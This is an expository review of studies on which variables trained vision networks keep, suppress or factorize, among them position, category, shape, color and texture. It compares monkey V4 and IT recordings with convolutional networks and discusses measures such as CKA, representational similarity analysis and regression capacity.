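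Hong and colleagues' finding that training made position easier to decode is in some tension with Xie and colleagues' finding that variation in position led to invariance in the last two layers of networks trained on category. But Hong and colleagues measured the overall effect of training on position, while Xie and colleagues measured the effect of variation in position. Both findings could hold in one network if training made position easier to decode for reasons that had little to do with how much position varied.

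### Counting the neurons that a readout needs

A decoder's error on held-out images measures its accuracy when it uses every recorded site, but does not directly measure how efficiently the area represents the variable. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) reanalyzed the recordings that Hong and colleagues had decoded, using a measure designed to quantify that efficiency.

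The measure, called regression capacity, fixes the permitted error in advance and asks how few dimensions of neural activity would be enough. Take horizontal position. Slatton and colleagues divided its range into five equal intervals, and for each interval they collected the neural responses to 15 images. The object's size, vertical position and background could all vary among the 15, so the responses formed a cloud instead of a single point. A set of weights w is acceptable if, for every response x in every cloud,

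|w · x − y| ≤ ε

where y is the position assigned to that interval and ε is the permitted error. The researchers then projected the responses at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension N is the smallest number at which acceptable weights still exist at least half the time, and the capacity is

α = P / N

where P is the number of intervals, here five. If one area needed 50 dimensions and the next needed 25, for example, capacity would double from 0.1 to 0.2.

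Capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position rose from the pixels to V4 and again from V4 to IT, which agrees with the cross-validated decoding. According to Slatton and colleagues, the new measure has the advantage that its value can be converted directly into the number of neurons a downstream reader would need to decode the variable to the chosen accuracy. To explain why capacity changes, they derived a formula for spherical clouds, in which capacity rises as the clouds become smaller or extend in fewer dimensions. An area can therefore make position easier to decode by reducing how much other properties vary its responses to images with the same position.

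The neuron count is not comparable with the estimate of 1,414 sites for horizontal position. That estimate was for matching people on images the decoder had not seen, whereas the condition here applies only to the 75 responses in the analysis. Any 75 linearly independent responses can be fitted exactly with 75 weights, whatever they represent, so the critical dimension could not have exceeded 75. The researchers also computed capacity separately within each category and averaged the results, so no single readout had to work for both animals and fruit. The rise from V4 to IT is more informative than the counts, and it confirms the earlier analysis without adding new monkeys.

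### Factorization from V4 to IT

If IT makes both category and position easier to read out, the same neurons must carry both without one interfering with the other. Factorization would allow this. According to *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* (2025), factorization should arise if neurons' tuning to one feature is independent of their tuning to another.

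Lindsey and Issa looked for factorization in existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, made while monkeys viewed 64 objects in varying poses against varying backgrounds. In both areas, identity was more factorized from pose and background than in a shuffled control. Factorization increased from V4 to IT.

Invariance to everything other than identity also increased from V4 to IT. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, which Yamins sums up in his lecture by stating flatly that IT is not invariant. The invariance score measures shares of variance, and position can take up a smaller share in IT than in V4 while becoming easier to decode, as it did from the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest. The older theory was right that responses in IT depend less on pose and background relative to identity, but wrong that information about pose and background must therefore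 be disappearing.

To find out how much factorization contributes to recognition, Lindsey and Issa altered the recorded data. They rotated the average responses to the 64 objects so that the differences between objects lay more along the directions in which responses to a single object varied. This reduced factorization without changing the invariance score or the mean firing rates. A linear decoder then became much worse at identifying the object, in both V4 and IT. Invariance alone therefore does not explain how well a linear decoder can identify objects from these areas. Because the rotation was applied to recorded data and not to activity in a living brain, the result does not show that the monkey's own recognition depends on factorization.

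### Factorization and invariance across many networks

To test networks, Lindsey and Issa made 4,000 images that varied lighting, background, pose and viewpoint one at a time, which the monkey experiments had not done. They ran the images through a range of vision models. Some had been trained on object labels, some had learned without labels by matching different views of the same image, and others had been trained on auxiliary tasks that also needed no labels. They compared these models with a ResNet-50 that had random weights.

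In the final layers, training increased factorization for all four variables. Its effect on invariance was mixed:

| Variable | Factorization after training | Invariance after training | Relation of invariance to match with brain and behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Higher | Usually higher | Positive |
| Lighting | Higher | Usually higher | Positive |
| Object pose | Higher | Usually lower | None or negative |
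| Camera viewpoint | Higher | Usually lower | None or negative |

Trained networks were thus typically less invariant to pose and viewpoint than an untrained network. Part of this difference may come from how the invariance score is calculated. Suppose pose accounts for 20% of the variance in the activations and background for 40%. If training halves the variance due to background and changes nothing else, the total variance falls to 80% of its original value and pose's share rises to 25%. Invariance to pose then drops from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the responses to pose are unchanged. A fall in this score is therefore weaker evidence that training strengthened a variable than a rise in a probe's accuracy would be. The increase in factorization does not have this problem, because factorization compares one part of the pose variance with the total pose variance.

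The last column of the table comes from twelve datasets, six from macaques and six from humans. In each species, two covered V4, two covered IT or the corresponding higher visual areas in humans, and two recorded behavior in recognition tasks. For the neural datasets, Lindsey and Issa fitted a linear mapping from each model's activations to the responses of neurons, or of small volumes of brain tissue in human scans, and scored how well the mapping predicted those responses. They then asked whether models with higher factorization or invariance had better scores.

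Factorization correlated positively with the match for all four variables, consistently across species and kinds of measurement. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with a better match, but invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. In one set of human behavioral data, the models most invariant to pose matched people noticeably worse. The brain seems to resemble models that reduce the influence of background and lighting while keeping pose and viewpoint in separate directions.

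Among already capable models, object-recognition accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a model matched the brain, so accuracy alone does not seem to explain why factorized models match it better. In eight comparisons with IT and its human counterpart, across four datasets and two scoring methods, classification accuracy alone gave correlations between −0.10 and 0.37. Adding the factorization of pose as a second predictor raised them to between 0.47 and 0.89. The improvement also appeared when predicting the scores of models left out of the fit. Adding the number of dimensions in a model's activity instead did not produce a similar improvement for the neural data.

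The pattern held among models with the ResNet-50 architecture alone. It also held when they measured factorization in ordinary film, using footage from an observer moving through a city for viewpoint and footage of objects moving in front of a nearly still camera for pose. The result therefore does not depend on the artificial scenes. But it is still a correlation across models that differed in their training objectives and much else, so another feature of training could have improved both factorization and the match with the brain.

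### Possible causes of the increase

In Hong and colleagues' network, categorization and the representation of position and pose improved together. This is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off in which a representation must lose position and pose to support better categorization. It is less clear why they improved together, but there are at least two plausible explanations.

One possible explanation is facilitation. Objects appeared in many positions and poses, so the network may have had to work out where an object was and which way it faced in order to categorize it reliably. The other is that position information was a by-product of learning to categorize. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, and its outputs keep the image's layout until later layers remove it by pooling. As the filters become better at responding to parts of objects and ignoring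 the background, the location of the strongest responses becomes a better guide to the object's position. This would happen even if every object in the training photographs had been in the center.

A variability ablation could distinguish these explanations. A network trained only on centered objects should represent position about as well as one trained on the usual images if position is a by-product, but less well if facilitation is responsible. Hong and colleagues trained a second network on a different set of images, but these varied less in both background and pose, so the effect of either cannot be isolated. Lindsey and Issa compared models that differed in many ways, and did not train matched models on data in which a single variable was held constant.

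The monkey results also provide little evidence about distance, the target variable in Xie and colleagues' first network. An object's apparent size depends on both its distance and its real size, so decoding apparent size from IT does not show whether IT represents distance. Gunay (2025), in *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex*, described depth in IT as relatively unexplored and set out to decode it from responses to 465 photographs of single objects.

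## Shape, texture and color: what training suppresses

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that when they trained a network to classify shape, texture or color, the other two usually became harder to decode than before training. By contrast, the network that Hong and colleagues trained to categorize photographs represented position better as it learned.

Researchers disagreed at the time about what happens to variables that a task does not need. One theory held that deep networks discard them, while Hong and colleagues had decoded many of them from a trained network. Both could be partly right, because a variable can become harder to decode during training and still be decodable well above chance.

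### Images in which the variables are independent

Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of synthetic images. In the Navon images, which follow a psychology experiment from 1977, many small copies of one letter form a large letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. They drew every pair of different letters at five positions, which gave 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images, and rotated the large and small letters independently.

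Each Trifeature image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors, at a random position and angle. The researchers drew 100,000 images, 100 of each combination, but trained each network on only 3,430 and validated it on 3,570. The training images used seven of the ten values of each variable. The validation images included values of the non-target variables that were absent from training, so a network trained to classify color might have to identify the color of a red triangle when its training images contained no triangles.

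They trained two convolutional networks from scratch, ResNet-50 and the older, shallower AlexNet. Their probe was multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear probe for more than two classes. Given the activations h at a layer, it assigns class k the probability

P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

and fitting consists of adjusting the weights w and offsets b to make the correct classes as probable as possible. The researchers tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each probe and kept the best. This matters for the untrained baseline, which a single fixed penalty can understate. They always fitted the probes to images in which the variables were uncorrelated, so a probe for shape could not succeed by detecting color.

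### Decodability before and after training

Probes could decode much about the images before the networks were trained. On the Trifeature images, a probe could read color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and also from an untrained ResNet-50. Shape was the next most decodable, and texture the least. On the Navon images, probes on the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50 and 4.3% for chance. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers but stayed above chance.

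Training made the target variable more decodable unless it was already at ceiling. Non-target variables, such as color in a network trained on shape, generally became less decodable than in the untrained network, though they remained above chance. This happened in both architectures and on both sets of images.

Hong and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Position was tied to recognizing the object in their network, whether it helped the network categorize or was a by-product. Color, by contrast, doesn't help identify an object's shape when every shape comes in every color.

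Some features of the experiment could have made the suppression stronger than usual. Hermann and Lampinen cut AlexNet's fully connected layers from the standard 4,096 units to 29 for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, to match the small number of classes. A layer of 29 units that has to separate seven shapes has little capacity to represent anything else, and they left the effect of width as an open question. Narrow layers can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 also suppressed non-target variables in its final pooled layer, which has 2,048 units. The training sets were also tiny compared with the 1.3 million images Xie and colleagues used. The probes covered only the upper layers, so the results do not show whether color survived intact in the lower ones.

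### When a second variable also predicts the label

Shape, texture and color are often correlated in real photographs, so a non-target variable may carry information about the label. Hermann and Lampinen reproduced this correlation by pairing values at random, for example triangles with red and trapezoids with orange, and setting the probability that an image followed the pairing. These training sets had 4,900 images.

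With the probability at 1, either variable was enough to determine the label. When color and shape were paired, a probe could decode color almost perfectly from AlexNet but did much worse on shape. In the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, shape was less decodable than before training. When shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to decode, and in the last convolutional layer texture was less decodable than before training. The pattern was the same in ResNet-50. In the untrained networks too, color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

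Which of shape, texture and color a network relies on most depends on the images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed cues from photographs and measured how much accuracy a network kept. It kept the most with only shape, less with only texture, and almost none with only color. Color is easy to extract, but it gives little information about what most photographs show.

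In another set of experiments, the target variable always determined the label, and a second variable took the value paired with the target's value with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The second variable's decodability was roughly constant across correlations and generally at or below the untrained baseline. It rose slightly above the baseline only at 0.9. Hermann and Lampinen had expected decodability to increase with the correlation.

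These results count against the assumption that a network will learn any variable that helps to predict its labels. At a probability of 0.7, a network could have classified 70% of shapes correctly from color alone, but color was no better represented than when it was useless. Ignoring color did not lower the networks' accuracy, however, because a correlated variable adds no information about the label once a network can identify the target perfectly. A harder test would use a variable that the network can't ignore without losing accuracy.

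### Easy variables against reliable ones

For that test, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first sixteen digits contained an easy variable, which a single linear layer could extract. The other sixteen contained a hard one, whether two particular digits differed, which is the same computation as detecting the edge in the two-pixel image. The hard variable agreed with the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy one did, from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%, and trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples.

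When the easy variable was 80% reliable, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. This was a real mistake. Suppose the two variables disagree, with the hard one indicating a label of 1 and the easy one a label of 0. The errors were independent, so the odds in favor of 1 are

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25

The best policy is therefore to follow the hard variable every time, which gives 90% accuracy. Following the easy one gives 80%.

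Probes on the last hidden layer could decode the easy variable fairly well even when it was useless, but could decode the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. A linear probe could still recover individual input digits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the input that did not help predict the label. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard variable without computing the variable itself.

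Hermann and Lampinen describe the hard variable as suppressed, but color was suppressed in a different way. Probes could not decode the hard variable before training either, so the network failed to learn it rather than losing it. In runs where the easy variable was only 65% reliable, a probe could already decode it with about 75% accuracy before training. The network learned the easy variable first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one.

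The result came from lists of digits, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar preference in images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape gave a clue to the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if the square was the better clue. In fully connected networks, the bias was small when every layer was linear, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and it grew with depth.

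A training set of 256 examples is very small, and the preference for easy variables may depend on that. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a formula for how it should change with more data. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A network that predicts from variable v needs

J(v) = L(v) + N × ℓ(v)

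bits, where L(v) is the cost of describing how to extract v from the image, N is the number of training images and ℓ(v) is the average cost of correcting the predictions for each image. A simple variable has a low L and an unreliable one has a high ℓ. The network should therefore switch from color to shape when N exceeds

N* = (L(shape) − L(color)) / (ℓ(color) − ℓ(shape))

In one task, the network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its color gave it 75% of the time. Correcting the predictions made from color takes 0.81 bits per image. If shape took 811 more bits to describe than color, the network should switch from color to shape at about 1,000 images.

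Marty and colleagues estimated L from how quickly a network learned each variable when the others carried no information. They then varied the reliability and complexity of the variables and recorded when trained networks switched from relying on one variable to relying on another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts an abrupt switch. So with more data, the network in the 2020 experiment might well have come to rely on the hard variable.

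When two variables are equally reliable, the denominator of N* is zero, and the formula predicts that the network will rely more on the simpler variable however large the training set. On this account, a network trained on millions of images in which color and shape were perfectly correlated would still rely more on color. Marty and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks, and they measured which variable drove the output but not which variables a probe could decode.

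### Closer to an untrained network than to each other

Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations, using a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. For each network they computed a table of how differently it responded to every pair of images i and j,

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the list of activations for image i. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their tables. Nothing in the calculation requires the units of one network to correspond to those of the other.

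On the Trifeature images, two networks trained on shape had a similarity of 0.62, about the same as two untrained networks, while two networks trained on texture had a similarity of 0.41. Networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network.

Enhancement and suppression together would make two networks trained on different features more similar to an untrained network than to each other. Suppose that color and shape contribute equally to the untrained network's table and that their contributions are uncorrelated. If training on color leaves only the color part, the trained network's table correlates with the untrained one at 1/√2, or 0.71. The same is true of a network trained on shape. But the correlation between the two trained networks' tables is 0. Greater similarity to an untrained network can therefore occur even when training changes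 the representation a great deal.

The same paper exposed a weakness in the measure. By this measure, a network trained to output both the easy and the hard variable from the lists of digits closely resembled one trained with a perfectly reliable easy variable, even though the first had also learned the hard variable.

### When every variable is a target

A network may represent a variable weakly because the variable is hard to compute or because it is of little use for the network's task, and the 2020 experiments could not separate these two reasons. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the second reason by training networks to output several independent variables at once, each through its own output. They measured what share of the variance in the activations each variable explained,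 using the same reverse regression that Kutluozen and colleagues used for position.

In the simplest case, the easy variable was the value of a single input digit and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. A fully connected network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that the easy variable still explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5%. The easy variable's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

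Part of the gap came from the order of learning. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard variable first. Another part arose because a network can compute a hard variable in several ways. For example, it can detect that two binary digits differ by checking that at least one is 1 but not both, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard variable first and also counted all the variance due to the digits that determine it.

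Vision networks did not always represent the easiest variable most strongly. The researchers trained networks to report an object's color, texture and shape together. In plain convolutional networks, color explained the most variance at the final pooling layer. In ResNets, which have connections that add a layer's input to its output, shape explained the most, although these networks still learned color first. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, color and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network. How easily a variable can be decoded from an untrained network is thus a useful guide to how strongly a trained one will represent it, but the architecture and the task can reverse the order.

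The follow-up also makes similarity scores harder to interpret. Two networks that both computed the same kind of hard variable could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Low similarity between networks trained on shape and networks trained on texture may therefore partly reflect the many ways of computing a hard variable. The probe results do not have this problem, because a probe can find a variable even if it explains little of the variance.

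### Evidence that classification preserves other variables

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the suppression result. They trained networks only to classify the category of an object in simple images made under controlled conditions, then used linear probes to predict other variables. For ResNet-18, the correlations between the predicted and true values were high:

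| Images and non-target variable | Probe on raw pixels | Probe on trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The baseline here is the pixels rather than an untrained network, so the improvement combines the effect of training with that of the architecture, which could be large. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed two large vision transformers on three of these kinds of images, the untrained versions reached an R² of 0.61 on MPI 3D, against 0.85 after pretraining. On Shapes 3D, training made no difference to the score. Those are different networks, but the comparison suggests that some of the large gains over pixels come from the architecture. A ResNet-18 could even have suppressed object size during training and still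 scored far above the pixel baseline.

Reizinger and colleagues also proved that a network's activations are a linear function of the latent variables, including those that are not labels, if each class forms a cluster around its own point in the space of latent variables and the network reaches the lowest possible classification loss. The proof requires enough classes, with their centers spread out in every direction of that space. The Trifeature images don't meet this condition. Every color comes in the same mixture of shapes, so the color classes are not spread out along shape, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a network trained on color to keep shape.

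### Suppression without a variability ablation

The untrained baseline shows that training made non-target variables less decodable, but not that this happened because those variables varied across the training images. A network trained on shape saw the same shapes in seven colors, and may have learned to ignore color because it had to give the same answer for all of them. Training may instead have converted units to detect shape, with color lost as a side effect. In that case, the loss would have happened even if every image had been red.

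The validation procedure may also have contributed to the suppression. Hermann and Lampinen kept the version of each network that was most accurate on the validation images, which contained unfamiliar colors and textures. This favors versions that respond less to color and texture.

Only an experiment that removes the variation in color could distinguish between the explanations. It would test whether a network trained on images of a single color keeps more color information than the ordinary network. The Trifeature collection already contained enough images for this test. It has 4,900 images in each color (seven shapes, seven textures and 100 versions of each combination), and the original networks trained on 3,430 images.

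## Rendered objects: removing a variable's variation from the training images

Xie and colleagues removed the variation in either category or position from their training images of rendered objects. They found that variation usually made the non-target variable easier to decode. Hermann and Lampinen's study, which used colored shapes, did not include this kind of test.

### Similar networks from different targets

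Xie and colleagues asked whether networks trained on position, distance or rotation would predict activity in the brain's ventral stream as well as networks trained to categorize objects. Most of the networks that best predict this activity learned to categorize objects, which seems to imply that the ventral stream also developed for categorizing. An earlier conference contribution by Xie, Alter and colleagues (2024), *Learning only a handful of latent variables produces neural-aligned CNN models*, had reported that training on a few latent variables was enough to produce models aligned with neural activity.

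The researchers scored a network's brain alignment by how well its activations predicted recorded neural activity. A network trained on distance alone scored 0.399, and one trained on all the tasks together scored 0.411. The first network had a single labeled output and the second had 674, as Xie and colleagues list in their conference slides:

| Training task | Labeled outputs |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1 |
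| Horizontal and vertical position | 2 |
| Rotation | 6 |
| Distance, position and rotation | 9 |
| Category | 117 |
| Individual object model | 548 |
| All of these | 674 |

Among the networks trained on spatial tasks, those that performed better also had higher brain alignment, according to the MIT News article *A visual pathway in the brain may do more than recognize objects* (Trafton, 2025).

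Nearly equal scores could mean that the networks had learned similar representations, or that they had learned different ones that happened to match the brain equally well. To find out, Xie and colleagues compared the networks with each other using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same images, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and with every column centered on its mean. In its common linear form,

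CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, leaving out a constant factor that cancels. The denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. Two representations with no linear relation score 0. As with representational similarity analysis, the units of the two networks do not have to correspond.

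CKA doesn't measure whether a probe can decode the same variables from two networks. Suppose each network has one unit for distance and one for category, and the two variables are uncorrelated. In the first network the distance unit has a variance of 4 and the category unit a variance of 1, and in the second these are reversed. CKA is then (4 + 4)/17, or 0.47, although a linear probe could decode both variables perfectly from either network. Now suppose that both networks have a unit with a variance of 9 for the same variable, and each also has a unit with a variance of 1 for something the other lacks. CKA is then 81/82, or 0.99, even though each network has a variable that can't be decoded from the other.

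In the early and middle layers, the networks trained on different targets had very similar representations. Xie told Trafton that in the early layers "you cannot tell these models apart by just looking at their representations". The researchers also mapped the networks, placing those with more similar representations closer together. The networks clustered until the last few layers and began to separate at about the first block of ResNet's fourth and final stage.

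Some of the similarity in the early layers may come from a bias in CKA. Without a correction, the score is too high when a layer has many more units than there are images. For example, two networks of 6,515 units each, with independent random numbers as activations, would score about 0.77 on 2,000 images. With the standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the first stage of ResNet-18 outputs 200,704 numbers per image and the last stage outputs 25,088, so an uncorrected score would be inflated more in the early layers, where the networks looked most alike. The bias is smaller for real activations because they are strongly correlated, and a corrected formula removes most of it.

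The architecture may also make early layers similar, regardless of how the networks are trained. Mehta and Bonner (*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, 2026) found that training had little effect on how well networks matched early visual areas in humans, and that an untrained network matched macaque V1 best. Similarity in the middle layers is therefore better evidence that networks with different targets learned the same things.

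Xie and colleagues suggested that the networks converged because they had all trained on the same images. Each network learned its target and, according to the slides, "inadvertently learned non-target latents due to their variability". If so, removing that variability from the images should make the non-target variables harder to decode.

### One category, or every object in the center

The ordinary training set, TDW-117, has 1.3 million images of 548 three-dimensional object models. Xie and colleagues made the one-category and centered-object sets the same size, because otherwise they could not have separated the effect of variation from the effect of having less data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each set and probed all of them on the same 2,000 fully varied images. A higher probe score for the non-target variable after training with full variation supports facilitation, and a lower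 score supports invariance.

The figure of 6,515 activations, to which the researchers reduced larger layers by random projection, matches a bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A random projection of n points into k dimensions can preserve all the squared distances between them to within a proportion ε if

k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 2,000 images and an error of 10%, this gives 6,515 dimensions. The projection therefore keeps the overall arrangement of the images and is unlikely, by itself, to make a probe fail.

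A more serious limit is the small number of images. If the 117 categories are equally common, the 1,600 images used to fit each probe include only about 14 per category, and chance is 1/117, or 0.9%. With so few examples, the probe's score depends on how easily it can learn the categories from the activations, as well as how much information about them the activations contain. A network that encodes category in weak or scattered signals will score poorly even if a probe fitted to more images could recover the category.

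Recognizing individual object models may also have improved the category probe's performance. If the 2,000 images drew evenly on the same 548 models, about 95% of the images in each test fold showed a model that also appeared in the fitting images. The probe could then have classified a kettle correctly because it was fitted on other images of that kettle, even if it had learned nothing that kettles have in common. Keeping every image of a model in the same fold would prevent this, because the probe would be tested only on models absent from the fitting images.

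### Results for six pairs of variables

The researchers probed for category in networks trained on distance, position or rotation, and for position in networks trained on distance, rotation or category:

| Target | Non-target variable | Comparison training set | Probe score with full variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Category | One category | Higher |
| Position | Category | One category | Higher |
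| Rotation | Category | One category | Higher |
| Distance | Position | Centered objects | Higher |
| Rotation | Position | Centered objects | Higher |
| Category | Position | Centered objects | Higher in intermediate layers, lower in the last two |

The results favored facilitation in five pairs. Xie told Trafton that more variability in the non-target variables "actually helps the model learn a better representation". The abstract makes a more limited claim, attributing the similarity between networks only partly to this variability. Xie and colleagues plotted the probe scores by layer but did not tabulate them, so the direction of each effect is easier to cite than its size.

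The network trained on category did not simply discard position. The reversal near the output may occur because the intermediate layers have to locate the object before they can analyze its shape, while the last layers only need to keep what distinguishes the categories. ResNet-18 also averages each filter's output over the whole image just before its final layer, which tends to remove position. This averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the networks trained to output position have the same architecture, and position information must pass through the same averaging step to reach their output.

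An appendix reports a more direct test of why the networks are similar. As non-target variables varied more, the networks' representations became more similar to those of networks trained on other tasks. This is expected if facilitation occurs, because a distance network that also represents category should resemble a category network more closely.

A network can't learn to distinguish categories from images of only one, so a network trained to categorize must have seen more varied images than a distance network trained on the one-category set. That difference in training images could explain their lower similarity. Comparing a distance network with a rotation network would avoid this problem, since both can train on the same one-category images. If their similarity was also lower than when both trained on all 117 categories, a difference between the two networks' training images could not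 explain the drop.

The comparison with untrained networks, also in an appendix, separately tests whether training as a whole made a variable easier or harder to decode. Suppose a probe for position reached an R² of 0.5 on an untrained network, 0.3 on one trained on centered objects and 0.4 on one trained with full variation. Variation would have made position easier to decode, but training would still have suppressed it relative to the untrained network. So facilitation in Xie and colleagues' sense is compatible with the suppression Hermann and Lampinen found.

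### Unfamiliar test images

All the networks were probed on the same images, but those images resembled some networks' training images much more than others'. A distance network trained on one category was probed on objects from 116 categories that were absent from its training images. If its filters responded poorly to those objects, a probe for category would do badly even if training on varied categories did not itself make networks more likely to represent category. The full-variation network would do better because its training images were more like the probe images.

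Xie and colleagues could reply that they fitted new probes to the varied images, so the comparison network only had to respond differently to different categories, not produce the right answers for unfamiliar objects. Poor transfer is also less likely for position than for category, because a convolutional filter that learned to detect an edge in the center will detect the same edge near a corner.

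Removing a variable's variation from the training data doesn't always make the variable harder to decode. Ravichander and colleagues' language networks encoded tense about as well when every training sentence was in the past tense as when the sentences varied in tense.

In networks trained on category, position was easier to decode from the last two layers of the network that had seen only centered objects, even though the off-center test images were unfamiliar to it. A general failure on unfamiliar images would have produced the opposite result. But a network that has never seen an object near the left edge may respond to one unusually, and a probe can use that response as a clue to position. The effects of unfamiliar images could therefore be mistaken for facilitation in one pair of variables and for invariance in another.

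Researchers could separate these effects by crossing the variation in the training images with the variation in the probe images. For position, one network would train on objects anywhere in the image and the other on objects within a short distance of the center. The centered set itself would not work here, because a probe needs some variation in position to have anything to predict. Both networks would then face two sets of probe images:

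| Probe images | Prediction if variation teaches the network to represent position | Prediction if the narrow-range network only transfers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Objects near the center, familiar to both networks | Full-range network scores higher | Little difference |
| Objects anywhere, many unfamiliar to the narrow-range network | Full-range network scores higher | Full-range network scores higher |

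The first row distinguishes the two explanations. R² values are comparable only within a row, because R² depends on the variable's variance. A probe whose errors have a variance of 0.01 scores 0.99 when position has a variance of 1, but 0.75 when position has a variance of 0.04.

The same design would work for category. Researchers could train one network on 20 categories and another on all 117, with the same total number of images, and then probe both for the 20 shared categories. If the network trained on 117 categories still did better, unfamiliar objects could not explain its advantage. A tie would be harder to interpret, since 20 categories might already provide all the variation a network needs.

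Two other checks use the existing networks and need less computation. The first is to probe for the target on the same 2,000 images. If a one-category network trained on distance also represents distance badly on images of other categories, its low score for category is probably part of a general failure. The second is to recalculate the averages used in batch normalization, a standard step in ResNet-18 that rescales each filter's output. Those averages were collected during training and may be wrong for images with more variation. The researchers could recalculate them on varied images without changing the network's weights, then repeat the probes. An improvement would mean that part of the original difference came from poor scaling.

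### Fewer shapes as well as fewer categories

Reducing 117 categories to one also removed most of the individual objects. The full set has an average of about five objects per category, so in a set made from one category of average size, each object would appear in about 280,000 images, compared with about 2,400 in the full set. The training images would also include far fewer shapes, materials and sizes. Any of these differences could explain the difference in the probe's score.

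It is hard to say how much this matters, because a category is partly a grouping of shapes. Xie and colleagues could accept that the network responded to variety in shape and still maintain that variation in non-target variables improved its representation of those variables. But they could not conclude that the boundaries between categories mattered, because a distance network has no labels indicating whether two differently shaped chairs belong together.

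A researcher could separate the effect of category from that of shape by keeping the number of object models fixed. One network might train on five models from one category and another on five models from five categories, with each model appearing equally often. If both networks represented category equally well, variety in shape would probably explain the original effect. If the second network did better, that would suggest that differences between categories matter more than differences within them, though the researcher would have to check that its five models did not simply vary more in shape. At the other end of the range, the researcher could compare 117 models from 117 categories with 117 models from about 25.

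The choice of category may matter too. Round, plain objects would give a network less to learn from than objects with handles, legs and openings. To find out whether the result holds for other categories, the researchers would need to train networks on several one-category sets, each with a different category, rather than train more networks on the same set.

Removing variation in category also makes the target easier to predict. When all the objects have similar real sizes, apparent size is a good guide to distance, and a network may get by with a rough outline of the object. This shortcut would lead to larger errors on the full set, which contains objects of many sizes. The network trained on the full set may have developed better features because its task was harder. Xie and colleagues could reasonably call this a mechanism of facilitation, since variation in category made the task harder.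 But then variation that did not make the target harder to predict might have no effect. Varying the background while keeping the object's size and shape fixed would test this, because a busy background also makes distance harder to estimate but adds no variety in the objects. If probes for category improved as much as they did with 117 categories, the difficulty of the task would be a better explanation than variation in category.

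### Rotation labels that depend on the object

Category is not an independent variable when the target is rotation. Xie and colleagues point out that rotation depends on the object's identity, because each three-dimensional model has its own reference orientation. The label is in effect the object's orientation in the scene relative to that reference. If a chair model faces the camera at zero degrees and a kettle model points its spout to the right at zero degrees, the network has to tell the chair from the kettle to predict rotation correctly.

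An image of a bowl that looks the same from every side gives no information about the bowl's rotation around the vertical axis. A network that minimizes squared error should predict the average label for such a bowl and a more specific value for a kettle. Recognizing the kind of object can therefore reduce the network's error even when rotation is impossible to see.

A rotation network may therefore represent category because doing so helps it predict rotation. The comparison network, trained on one category, has fewer reference orientations to learn, so the probe would score lower on it even if variation that doesn't help with the task had no effect. The rotation network still learned a variable that was not among its labels, but this is weak evidence that networks learn non-target variables merely because they vary.

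Xie and colleagues could respond that category also became easier to decode in networks trained on distance and position, which do not use a different reference for each object. Horizontal and vertical position are the clearest case, because the same coordinates apply to a chair and a kettle. Distance is less clear, because information about an object's category can help the network estimate the object's real size.

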